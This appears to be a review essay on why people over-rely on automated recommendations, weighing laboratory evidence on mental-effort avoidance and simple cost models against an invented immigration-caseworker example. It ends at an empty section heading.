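# Mental effort as a cause of over-reliance on automated recommendations

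## The claim and the terms it uses

People who work with automated advice sometimes accept a recommendation that is wrong, or worse than what they would have decided alone. Researchers call this over-reliance. Much of the early work on it concerned pilots, but the same problem now comes up wherever software proposes a decision and a person makes the final one, as in hospitals, courts and welfare offices. One explanation is that disagreeing with the computer takes more mental effort than agreeing with it.

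An invented case shows how that might happen. A caseworker in an immigration office has sixty files to get through this week. When she opens one, the screen shows a category that a program has computed from the person's record, "refer for enforcement", say, or "no action". Under the category are two buttons. "Accept" closes the file and brings up the next one. "Reject" opens a text box, and the file stays open until she has typed a reason. The folder that goes with the file holds forty pages of letters and earlier decisions, and somewhere among them there may be a letter that makes the category wrong. She would need about twenty minutes to find out. (The case is made up, though a real immigration tool comes close to it.)

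The claim about this caseworker has three parts. The first is that people avoid mental effort, the second is that overriding the category takes more effort than accepting it, and the third is that officials defer to the category for this reason. The first is a general statement about psychology, which researchers can test in a laboratory on volunteers who have never done casework. The second depends on the screen and the office. A manager could reduce or remove the difference in effort by requiring a written reason for acceptances as well as overrides, or by putting the decisive letter next to the category. Even if the first two parts are true, officials might defer for another reason, such as trust in the tool, fear of blame or lack of time.

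The effort of overriding has two parts. *Checking effort* is the time and mental work needed to find out whether a recommendation is right, here the twenty minutes with the folder. *Justification effort* is the time and work needed to explain a decision, here the text box. Because of the checking effort, the caseworker may never open the folder, so she never learns that the category is wrong. Justification effort matters most when she has seen the letter and already thinks the program has made a mistake, but clicks "Accept" anyway because her workday is almost over. The *effort explanation* is the claim that people over-rely on recommendations because accepting them takes less time and effort than checking and overriding them.

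A *recommendation* is the score, category or action that an automated tool proposes for a case. *Reliance* means accepting a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. An *override* is a decision that departs from a recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that people override. *Algorithmic categorisation* means sorting people into administrative groups by a computed score or rule, which affects how an office treats them.

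Reliance is different from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

*Over-reliance* means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, or that is worse than the person's own judgment would have been. It therefore depends on whether the recommendation was good as well as on what the official did. If the caseworker accepts ten recommended categories without opening a folder, and nine are right, she has over-relied once, although she was equally careless all ten times. The effort explanation is about the carelessness. It predicts that people will accept good and bad recommendations alike without examining them, and only accepting the bad ones counts as over-reliance. With a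 very accurate tool, bad recommendations may be rare enough that accepting all of them unexamined is a sensible way to work.

### Automation bias

The behaviour is usually called *automation bias*, a term that comes from aviation. Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka set it out in a 1996 book chapter, "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids". Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own search for information. Mosier and Skitka call the cue a "heuristic replacement" for vigilance. A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information. For the caseworker, the rule would be "do what the screen says".

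Pilots had already shown this pattern in a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, recounted in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). An automated checklist told crews with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although their other instruments indicated that it was the wrong engine. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made that mistake.

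*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of this work, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a *commission error*, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The caseworker makes a commission error when she accepts "refer for enforcement" although a letter in the folder shows that an appeal is pending. She makes an omission error when the screen shows no warning and she overlooks a medical report that should have sent the file to a specialist.

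Skitka counted both kinds of error in an experiment with 80 undergraduates, who flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

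In the same experiment, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall than those without it, about 89 against 84, despite their errors. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it was right a little over 80 per cent of the time when it was right 94 per cent of the time, so over-reliance evidently does not require an inflated opinion of the tool. They did not report trying less hard than the other students or finding the task easier, which counts against a simple version of the effort explanation. But the questions about effort were about trying to steer better and respond faster, and someone can try hard at both without cross-checking an instruction.

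People who make commission errors may have failed to look at the contrary evidence, or may have looked and then discounted it. Skitka tried to find out which with written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. In the nuclear scenario, a student had to decide whether to shut down a reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed, and the page stated what each indicated and how reliable it was. Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1. The average was 0.04, practically zero, and the other two scenarios also showed no general preference for the computer. She concluded that people in the flight task had cut their search short rather than weighed the gauges and dismissed them.

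This fits fairly well with the idea that the effort of checking causes the bias, since the bias disappeared when nobody had to go and look. But it is far from proof, because the students were making choices on paper. Working on paper removed the joystick and the other distractions of the flight task as well as the work of looking.

Explanations of automation bias have long referred to mental effort. In a later study of two-person crews, Skitka and her colleagues connected the bias with a general tendency to take "the road of least cognitive effort". The behaviour is separate from its cause, however, since an observer can record that a pilot skipped the gauges without knowing why. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence but follow the machine anyway.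 They attribute the strong form to too much trust. The text box in the immigration office suggests another cause of the strong form, because an official can know that a category is wrong and have no particular faith in the program, but accept the category to save herself the typing.

### Frontline officials

The caseworker is a *frontline official*, a public employee who decides individual cases. The standard account of these officials comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called them street-level bureaucrats. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), he had in mind police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who deal with citizens constantly, have considerable independence, and make decisions that can seriously affect those citizens. They also tend to lack the time and information to do the job as they should. So they develop two aids to quick decisions,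 which Lipsky called simplifications (ways of seeing cases that make them easier to manage) and routines (habitual ways of handling cases).

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, gave examples of caseloads in public services. A legal services lawyer might represent 80 to 100 clients and be actively working for about a dozen. An observer of one criminal court found that it dealt with 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. Extra staff may not help much, in Lipsky's view, because demand for public services tends to grow until it has used up the new supply. A social worker who spends 60 per cent of her time on forms has that much less time for clients, and a compulsory text box adds to the paperwork.

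Officials were deciding by rule of thumb long before computers showed them a category, and accepting the category can become another routine. Lipsky's account also conflicts with the idea that officials weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. He thought that frontline officials often have to act before they can consider whether more information would be worth the search. If he is right, the caseworker never considered whether checking the folder was worth twenty minutes.

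The effort explanation faces a difficulty here, because a shortage of time is different from a dislike of mental effort. Spending twenty minutes on each of sixty files would take her twenty hours, half a working week, before she had spoken to anyone. An official who would gladly read every folder might still not have the time. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that errors forced by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, since the term presupposes contrary evidence that the person could realistically have consulted. Lipsky allowed that officials adopt simplifications to reduce anxiety as well as to work efficiently, so a routine is not in itself a sign of laziness.

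### Counting over-reliance

Offices that use such tools can usually count overrides, but a low override rate does not by itself show over-reliance. Suppose the caseworker handles 200 files and overrides the tool's category in ten of them, a rate of 5 per cent. The invented figures below are all consistent with that rate.

| Wrong categories among the 200 | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones accepted |
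|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Only the last column measures over-reliance, at least in the sense of accepting wrong recommendations, and filling it in requires knowing which categories were wrong. Raees and Papangelis object to experiments that report only how often people agree with a machine or switch to its answer, because readers can't tell from either rate whether the machine was right. Skitka could count errors because the gauges in her simulator were designed to be right.

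Knowing the right answer is not quite enough to identify over-reliance, because a person may have made the same mistake without the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer, saw the advice, and then made a final decision. If the first answer was right and the final one is wrong, the advice probably caused the error. If both were wrong in the same way, the agreement with the advice may be a coincidence. A common scoring method counts that case as over-reliance, while a newer one leaves it out. The caseworker sees the category as soon as she opens the file, so there is no first answer to compare. Her situation also differs from most of the experiments because 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers.

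Some administrative errors are obvious to anyone who reads the folder, such as a wrong category assigned because the program mixed up two people with the same name. Many categories can't be checked this way. If the screen shows a one-in-five risk that a man will stop reporting to the authorities, nothing he does later can refute that figure, though the records of a thousand similar people might. If the office detains him because of the score, it never finds out what he would have done. A label such as "priority" partly reflects a decision about whom the agency wants to deal with first, so two careful officials can disagree about it with no fact to settle the matter.

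Lipsky considered the performance of frontline agencies "difficult if not impossible to measure", and one of his examples shows the limits of using totals. In a single year, Boston's schools assigned 4,000 pupils to classes for children with intellectual disabilities (then called "retarded") and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed. Specialists would have expected each group to include about 2 per cent of children. Lipsky's explanation was that the city had special classes only for the first group, and that staff preferred the category they could use. Such lopsided totals are good evidence that something was wrong with the sorting, but they do not show which children the schools put in the wrong class. Counts of overrides from a public office have a similar limit. Together with a record of whether officials opened the folder, and for how long, they can show that officials relied heavily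 on the recommendations and checked very little. To call that over-reliance, someone would also have to show that the categories were wrong, or that the officials would have done better alone.

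## Laboratory evidence that people avoid mental effort

Psychologists assumed that people avoid mental effort long before anyone tested it. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed that when two actions bring the same reward, an animal or a person gradually learns to choose the one that takes less physical effort. He called this the "law of less work". Others extended the law to thinking. Gordon Allport, in a 1954 book on prejudice, argued that people put others into ready-made categories partly because it saves work, since effort, "except in the area of our most intense interests, is disagreeable". In 1981 Shelley Taylor described people as *cognitive misers*, who think as little as they can. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, collected many such remarks and found no direct experimental test of them.

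In 1955 Herbert Simon argued that people simplify because the human mind can't compare every option on every point, as the standard theory of choice requires. He proposed that they look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. Someone who satisfices may be quite willing to think hard but stops early because she can't examine everything, unlike a cognitive miser, who stops early to avoid the effort.

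### Counting mental steps

To compare decision rules, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, measured each rule's effort by counting the small mental steps it takes, such as reading a value, multiplying it by a weight, adding two numbers or comparing them. In their *effort-accuracy framework*, people choose a rule by weighing its effort against its chances of finding the best option.

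Suppose a woman is choosing between four flats. She has rated each from 1 to 10 on five attributes, where a higher rating is always better, and she knows how much each attribute matters to her. The weights are in brackets.

| Flat | Rent (5) | Commute (4) | Size (3) | Light (2) | Quiet (1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 95 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 75 |
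| C | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 100 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 90 |

If she weighs everything, she chooses C after 59 steps. She reads 20 ratings, multiplies each by its weight, does 16 additions to total the five products for each of the four flats, and makes three comparisons to find the highest total.

She could instead choose on rent alone, the attribute that matters most to her. That takes four readings and three comparisons if there is no tie, and she ends up with B, the worst of the four by her own weights. Or she could satisfice by taking the first flat that scores at least 5 on every attribute. Flat A passes after five readings and five comparisons. If C had been first on the list, she would have taken C.

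Now suppose a website has worked out the totals and marks C as her "best match". Following the recommendation takes one reading. Checking that no other flat is better would take the 59 steps the website saved her. Reading only C's five ratings would be quicker and would reveal a gross mistake, such as a flat with no windows, but it would not show whether D was better.

(This way of counting assumes that she remembers her weights and her minimum standards. Payne and colleagues also counted steps such as moving on to the next item, so their totals run higher.)

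To measure accuracy, they compared a rule's choice with the best choice and with a random one:

relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

A flat picked at random is worth 90 on average here, so satisficing scores (95 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90), or 0.5. Choosing on rent alone scores −1.5, which is worse than picking at random. One example proves little, but Payne and colleagues ran ten rules on a computer, with 200 random problems for each of 288 combinations of conditions. Each problem had two to eight options and two to eight attributes. The table gives their results for four of the rules, in problems where some options could be worse than another on every attribute.

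| Rule | Average steps | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, very unequal weights | The same, with a limit of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Add up ratings, ignore weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Most important attribute only | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Satisfice | 49 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

When one attribute matters far more than the others, looking at that attribute alone gives 90 per cent of the benefit of weighing them all, for less than half the effort. Under a tight time limit, weighing everything becomes one of the worst rules, because time runs out before the person has looked at all the options. An official with sixty files to finish in a week might therefore take shortcuts to be more accurate.

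Payne and colleagues also asked volunteers to choose among four gambles, with the payoffs and probabilities in boxes on a computer screen, and recorded which boxes they looked at. In the first half of the session, when the probabilities were similar, people looked at about 47 boxes if they had no time limit and about 18 if they had 15 seconds. Without a time limit, they also adjusted to the problem, spending 32 per cent of their looking time on the most likely outcome when the probabilities were similar and 42 per cent when one outcome was far more likely than the rest. Concentrating on one outcome saves the same number of steps in either case, so the adjustment suggests that they cared about choosing well.

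The step counts do seem to correspond to the effort people experience. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, trained people to use six decision rules and had them apply one rule per session to twenty problems. A weighted sum of the steps, in which a multiplication could count for more than a reading, predicted both how long people took and how much effort they reported. But the experimenters told people which rule to use, so they did not test whether people choose a rule because it has fewer steps. Outside the laboratory, people might choose such a rule to save time or to avoid mistakes.

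### Choosing the easier of two tasks

Kool and colleagues tried to remove those other reasons. In their first experiment, 43 people chose between two decks of cards on a screen 500 times, each time turning over a card with a coloured digit. If the digit was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour was the same as on the previous turn nine times out of ten, so people mostly repeated the same task. In the other deck it changed nine times out of ten, so they had to keep switching tasks. Nobody told them that the decks differed.

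On average, people chose the easier deck 68 per cent of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. The experimenters had told them the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they were not trying to leave early.

Errors were harder to rule out as the cause, because people made slightly more of them with the demanding deck. Kool and colleagues therefore looked at the 14 people who had made errors at a higher rate with the easier deck, and found that they still chose it 80 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because errors were rare (about 2 per cent). Someone who seldom used the demanding deck could easily make none there by luck, and such people would be over-represented among the 14. A later experiment with subtraction problems provides a better check. People chose problems that didn't require carrying 73 per cent of the time overall,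 and 62 per cent of the time before their first mistake in each round. So errors may account for part of the preference, but probably not all of it.

People may also have preferred the subtractions without carrying because they were quicker, taking about 1.2 seconds against 2.0 for those with carrying. Kool and colleagues designed a game to separate speed from effort. Players faced a board of 88 squares, partly covered with pieces, and won by either filling it or clearing it, four pieces at a time. The key that added pieces depended on a colour that kept changing, so a player who switched from filling to clearing had to reverse her response to each colour. In most games the number of pieces suddenly changed at some point, so a player who had been filling the board might find it almost empty and quicker to clear.

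After a jump, players pursued the slower goal 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent at the start of a game, when they had no earlier goal to abandon. They were giving up time to avoid a mental switch. When the experimenters paid other players for each game they finished, the figures were 32 and 30 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Players who got one cent per game behaved much like those who got ten. Kool and colleagues took the effect of payment as evidence that people dislike mental effort but will accept it for a reward. The effect also counts against the idea that players were merely stuck in a habit. Because one cent worked about as well as ten, the results suggest that the dislike was very weak, at least in this game.

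*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a larger version of the card experiment, in which about 800 people chose the easier option 65 per cent of the time, close to the original result. The preference can be much stronger if the two tasks differ more. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, people could either follow a simple colour cue or judge quantities, and they followed the colour cue on 87 per cent of trials.

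Who avoids effort most is less clear. In a study of only 19 people, Kool and colleagues found that those who were slower at switching between tasks avoided switching more (a correlation of 0.54), as expected if they found it harder. In the larger study, people with higher IQs were somewhat more inclined to take the easy option (a correlation of 0.21). An office therefore can't assume that its more able staff will do more checking.

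Twelve of the people in the card experiment said afterwards that they had noticed no difference between the decks, even once the experimenters had explained it, yet they had chosen the easier deck 71 per cent of the time. People can evidently avoid effort without knowing it. Skitka's questionnaire may therefore have missed some avoidance in the flight simulator study, where students with an automated aid made many errors but did not report trying less hard than the others. However, twelve people is a small sample, and *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, a comparison of several effort tasks, mentions evidence that people avoid the harder option more once they have noticed the difference.

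All these people were choosing between tasks that were equally good apart from the effort involved, so neither deck was a wrong choice. The caseworker with the immigration files has more at stake, because the effortless choice may wrongly put someone in detention. She might prefer the easier deck in a laboratory and still open the folder. The effort explanation requires people to give up something they value to avoid thinking, and in the board game they gave up only a few seconds.

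### What people will pay to avoid a harder task

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost of mental effort in money. They used a memory task called the *N-back*, in which letters appear one at a time and people say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. When N is 1, they only have to remember the previous letter, but when N is 4, they have to keep the last four in mind and update them every few seconds, which most people find very hard.

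Twenty-five younger adults (average age 22) and 25 older ones (average age 75) practised the different levels, then chose which to repeat for money. A typical first choice was between $2 for the 4-back and $1 for the 1-back. The offer for the 1-back then went up by 50 cents if the participant chose the 4-back, and down by the same amount if she chose the 1-back. The next change was 25 cents, then 12.5, and so on for six choices, until she found the two offers about equally attractive. The difference between the offers was how much avoiding the harder task was worth to her. Economists call this loss in value *discounting*, and researchers have since used effort discounting to study AI explanations.

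The younger adults valued $2 for the 4-back the same as 98 cents for the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02, about half the payment, to avoid the harder task. The older adults would give up $1.60. These choices had real consequences, because everyone then had to repeat one of the tasks they had chosen for the payment they had accepted.

People did much worse on the 4-back than on the 1-back, so they may have been giving up money to avoid failure rather than effort. However, Westbrook and colleagues had told them that payment depended on keeping up their effort, whatever their score. People also still placed less value on rewards for harder levels after the researchers adjusted statistically for accuracy and speed. Such adjustments are never perfect, but together with Kool's results they make it likely that people avoid effort itself.

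A second experiment varied the stakes. On average, people valued an offer of $1 for the 3-back at 60 cents and an offer of $5 at $3.07, so they gave up nearly the same share of the money in both cases. If the effort had reduced the value of every offer by a fixed amount, the $5 offer would have been worth $4.60. If officials behave the same way, one can't measure the effort of checking once and then assume that any more important case will outweigh it.

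People also differed greatly from the average. Some took the easy task almost regardless of what it paid, while others always took the hard one. Because the easy task never paid more than the hard one, participants could not show a preference for the hard task by accepting less money for it. Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Some participants may have found the 1-back boring, and the procedure would have recorded their cost of effort as zero when it was really below zero. The average cost is therefore probably somewhat too high.

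The difference between age groups is less well established than the basic finding. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that older people were not significantly more averse to effort in general. It found some evidence, from a few studies, that they were more averse to mental effort in particular.

### Whether effort is unpleasant

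People might avoid effort because it feels bad. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes a study in which participants were willing to accept physical pain to get out of a demanding mental task.

*The unpleasantness of thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) tested whether mental effort feels unpleasant. The meta-analysis covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, according to Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect*. In the underlying studies, people used a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index to rate how much effort a task took and how frustrated they felt. Tasks that took more effort were also more frustrating, and the association was strong (a standardised coefficient of 0.85, where 0 would mean no relation). It did not depend on any of the task features that David and colleagues examined. They concluded that mental effort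 is inherently aversive.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, call that conclusion premature. Westbrook's experiment, which used the same questionnaire, shows one reason for caution. Between the 1-back and the 4-back, the younger adults' ratings of effort rose from 6.7 to 15.5 on a scale that ends at 21. Their frustration rose from 5.9 to 11.7, and their sense of failure from 6.3 to 13.0. People usually do badly on hard tasks, and doing badly is frustrating, so comparing average ratings between tasks cannot separate the effect of effort on frustration from the effect of failure.

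Some evidence also suggests that effort and unpleasantness can vary separately. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both while they worked through a demanding memory task. The two ratings were closely related, but over the session effort tended to fall while discomfort tended to rise. Discomfort predicted whether people would be willing to do the task again, but effort did not. Whether people choose to make the effort may also matter. In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, effort that a task demanded was associated with negative feelings, and effort that people chose to put in was associated with positive ones. A caseworker who opens a folder because something about the case interests her may not find the next twenty minutes of work unpleasant at all.

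### People who like to think

Crosswords, chess and amateur mathematics are hard work, yet people do them without being paid. In a 2018 paper on what they called the effort paradox, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues argued that people value effort as well as avoid it, and sometimes value a result more because it was hard to achieve.

Kool and colleagues replied to this kind of objection by comparing a person doing a crossword to someone lifting weights. In their view the effort still counts against the activity, but the satisfaction outweighs it. They recognised that this reasoning could excuse any result, but answered that the theory still predicts that people will take the easier option when the other rewards are equal. Their experiments supported this prediction. This seems right as a defence of the general law, but it makes the law less useful for predicting behaviour in an office, where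 the other rewards are not equal. An official who checks a file may get the satisfaction of finding a mistake or of having treated someone fairly.

Some of the apparent preference for effort in the laboratory is accidental. In the first two of Kool's experiments, 6 of 67 people chose the harder option nearly two thirds of the time or more, but they may have liked a deck's colour or position. When the experimenters changed the appearance and position of the options from round to round, none of 37 new participants showed such a strong preference for the harder one.

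People may not avoid mental effort when the extra effort is small. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports two experiments that took account of each person's skill and offered two fairly similar levels of difficulty. People were largely indifferent as a group, and some individuals preferred the harder level. People might therefore avoid reading a forty-page folder but not mind glancing at one more line on the screen.

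Psychologists measure the more lasting differences between people with a questionnaire on *need for cognition*, the extent to which someone engages in demanding thinking and enjoys it. In Westbrook's first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition gave up less money to avoid the harder memory tasks. The relation was modest, with the amount people gave up accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores, so a manager could not use the questionnaire to pick out the officials who would check. But because people differ in this way, the same screen and text box could lead one official to accept many recommendations without examining them and another to accept very few that way.

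### When a simple rule is the better rule

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes the idea, implied by calling people cognitive misers, that they would decide better if they thought more. He argues that simple rules can predict better than complicated ones, even when effort is not a constraint, so using a heuristic is not an error in itself.

The argument depends on the difference between explaining past cases and predicting new ones. Suppose an official wants to predict which people will miss an appointment, and has records of thirty earlier cases with ten facts about each. A complicated rule gives every fact its own weight. With only thirty cases, some of those weights will reflect coincidences, such as three of the people who missed appointments living on the same street. The rule will fit the thirty cases very well and then do badly on the thirty-first. A rule that uses only the best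 single fact doesn't need all those weights, so coincidences have fewer ways to distort it. It will miss some real patterns, but when cases are few and the world is unpredictable, it can still be the better choice.

Payne's simulation could not have shown this advantage, because it defined the right answer as the option with the highest weighted total. Without a time limit, no shortcut could do better than weighing everything. That definition is reasonable for the woman choosing a flat, who knows what she wants, but less so for an official predicting what a stranger will do, since nobody can tell her the correct weights.

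Gigerenzer's point applies to following the program's recommendation as much as to any other simple rule. Reading more of the folder can make the official's decision worse if she gives too much weight to a vivid but irrelevant detail and overrides a correct category. But if the program never had access to the letters in the folder, and the letters often settle the case, following the rule saves her the same effort but leads to mistakes that a few minutes' reading would have prevented.

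## Models of the choice between accepting and overriding

Whether a caseworker gains from reading the file depends on how much work it takes, how much it would improve her decision, and how much a mistake would matter to her. Several researchers have put these quantities into formulas, which can't show that officials behave this way but do make clear what would follow if they did. One consequence is that a rule requiring officials to explain their overrides can stop them from reading the file at all.

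### Following the less accurate adviser

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who sees a recommendation and either accepts it or works out the answer herself. They use five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the recommendation is right.
- P_H is the probability that her own answer would be right if she worked it out.
- γ (gamma) is what she gains from a right decision.
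- β (beta) is what she loses from a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is what working it out costs her in time or mental effort.

If she accepts, she gains γ with probability P_AI and otherwise loses β. If she works it out, she gains γ with probability P_H, otherwise loses β, and pays λ either way. So she does at least as well by accepting if

P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β ≥ P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

Adding β to both sides and dividing by γ + β gives

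P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If thinking took no effort, she would accept the tool's recommendation only when the tool was at least as accurate as she was. Effort lowers the accuracy she requires by λ/(γ + β).

If a caseworker gains 10 points for a right decision, loses 30 for a wrong one, and loses 4 for the effort of working through the file, that effort lowers the accuracy the tool needs for her to accept its recommendation by 4/40, or 10 percentage points. When she would be right 90 per cent of the time and the tool is right 85 per cent of the time, accepting is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4 points, and working through the file is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 4 = 2. So she accepts, and lets through 15 errors per 100 files instead of the 10 she would have made herself. She knows how accurate the tool is and has reasoned correctly. Holstein and colleagues conclude that people can over-rely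 even with perfect information.

The framework comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, which gives a more extreme example. A person who never makes mistakes loses half a unit of utility through the effort of solving a task herself, and loses one unit if she accepts a wrong answer. If a right answer is also worth one unit, she should accept any recommendation that is at least 75 per cent likely to be right.

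Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but whether it is one depends on whose gains and losses γ and β represent. If they include everyone's, accepting is the sensible policy. In the caseworker's 100 files, it saves 400 units of work, while the five additional errors lose only 200, because each turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 30. The problem arises when a wrong decision harms the person in the file far more than it harms the caseworker. If β were 400 instead of 30, the saved work would lower the accuracy required of the tool by only one percentage point, and a tool that was right 85 per cent of the time would not be good enough.

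An official on a fixed salary may gain nothing from a right decision and lose very little from a wrong one. As γ + β shrinks towards zero, λ/(γ + β) grows without limit, and she accepts whatever the system recommends. Holstein and colleagues are especially concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where caseloads are heavy and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgment.

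The formula also implies that people will think for themselves when enough is at stake, but only if λ stays the same as the stakes rise. In Westbrook's memory experiment, the cost of effort rose almost in proportion to the payment. If λ, the effort cost of reading a file, grows with the file's importance in the same way, λ/(γ + β) barely shrinks. But a memory game for a few dollars is weak evidence about detention cases, where the same proportion may not hold.

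One remedy is to pay for the effort. If the person receives a bonus θ (theta) whenever she works out the right answer herself, the rule becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

A bonus of λ/P_H makes the last term zero, so that she accepts only if the tool is at least as accurate as she is. For the caseworker that would be 4/0.9, or about 4.4. An office would have to know how hard each case was for each official to set the right amount, which Holstein and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. (They also tested bonuses in an experiment.)

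Working out an answer is different from overriding, because the caseworker may read the whole folder and still agree with the program. The model describes when people will think, but it assumes that accepting and rejecting are equally easy afterward, whereas the caseworker's "Reject" button comes with a text box that adds effort.

### Adding the written reason

The following extension is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The caseworker can accept the category without checking it, or check it and override it if she finds an error.

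- e is the probability that the category is wrong.
- c is the cost of a check.
- d is the probability that a check finds the error, if there is one.
- L is the official's loss if she lets a wrong category stand.
- j is the cost of writing a reason for an override.
- a is the cost of writing a reason for an acceptance.

To keep things simple, a check never makes a right category look wrong. Accepting unexamined costs her a + e·L on average. If she checks, she pays c straight away. With probability e·d she then finds an error and writes an override reason, and otherwise she writes an acceptance reason. With probability e·(1 − d) there is an error that she misses. The average cost of checking is therefore

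c + e·d·j + (1 − e·d)·a + e·(1 − d)·L

Subtracting this from the cost of accepting unexamined shows that checking pays if

e·d·(L + a − j) > c

The left side is the chance of finding an error multiplied by what she saves by correcting it.

Suppose the tool is wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1) and a check finds 80 per cent of the errors (d = 0.8). Her loss from an uncorrected error is 30, and the effort of a check is 2. If she never has to give reasons, the left side is 0.08 × 30 = 2.4, which is more than 2, so she checks. If she has to give a reason for overriding, and this takes an effort of 10, the left side falls to 0.08 × (30 − 10) = 1.6, so she stops checking. If accepting also requires a reason that takes the same effort, the left side returns to 2.4 and she checks again.

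| Reasons required | Average cost of accepting unexamined | Average cost of checking first | Errors left in 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 20 |
| For overrides only | 3.0 | 3.4 | 100 |
| For both | 13.0 | 12.6 | 20 |

In the middle row, she would still override if a colleague handed her the decisive letter, because the effort of 10 is less than the loss of 30 it would avoid. But she never looks for the letter, because having to write a reason makes the search not worthwhile. A manager who introduced the text box to prevent careless overrides would leave five times as many errors in the files.

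The harm done by the text box depends on how much effort it takes to give a reason for an override. If acceptances need no reason and the effort of justifying an override is below 5, she continues to check. Between 5 and 30, she stops checking but would correct an error she happened to notice. Above 30, she accepts categories she knows to be wrong. The last two ranges correspond to the weak and strong forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish, and neither requires excessive trust in the tool. The office could not easily tell them apart by counting overrides, since there would be hardly any in either case. It could tell them apart by showing the decisive letter next to the category on the screen, because officials who had only stopped checking would then start to override again.

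Asking for both reasons adds 10 units of effort to every file just to make a 2-unit check worthwhile. Reducing the check to 1.5 units would also make it worthwhile, and would save work. With these numbers, asking for both reasons works only if the acceptance reason takes more than 5 units of effort. If she can paste "I agree with the assessment" into every file, a is close to zero and the middle row applies again. But if she has to read the folder to write an honest reason, she will have done most of the check by the time she has written it.

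L is the caseworker's own loss, and the loss to the person in the file may be a hundred times larger. Someone wrongly detained might lose the equivalent of 3,000 units, but that loss affects the caseworker's choice only if she cares about it or someone holds her responsible. If errors come to light one time in ten and then cause her 300 units of trouble, L is 30. If they never come to light, L comes entirely from her conscience. A conscientious caseworker may have a very high L, and then the same text box won't stop her from checking.

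The habit of leaving folders unopened could develop without any calculation. An official who usually finds nothing in the folders she opens, and has extra typing to do when she does find something, may gradually stop opening them. That would be close to what Hull had in mind with his law of less work. This explanation doesn't require officials to do the arithmetic sixty times a week, which may seem unlikely, or to weigh up the value of more information, which Lipsky doubted they do at all.

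### Reading until sure enough

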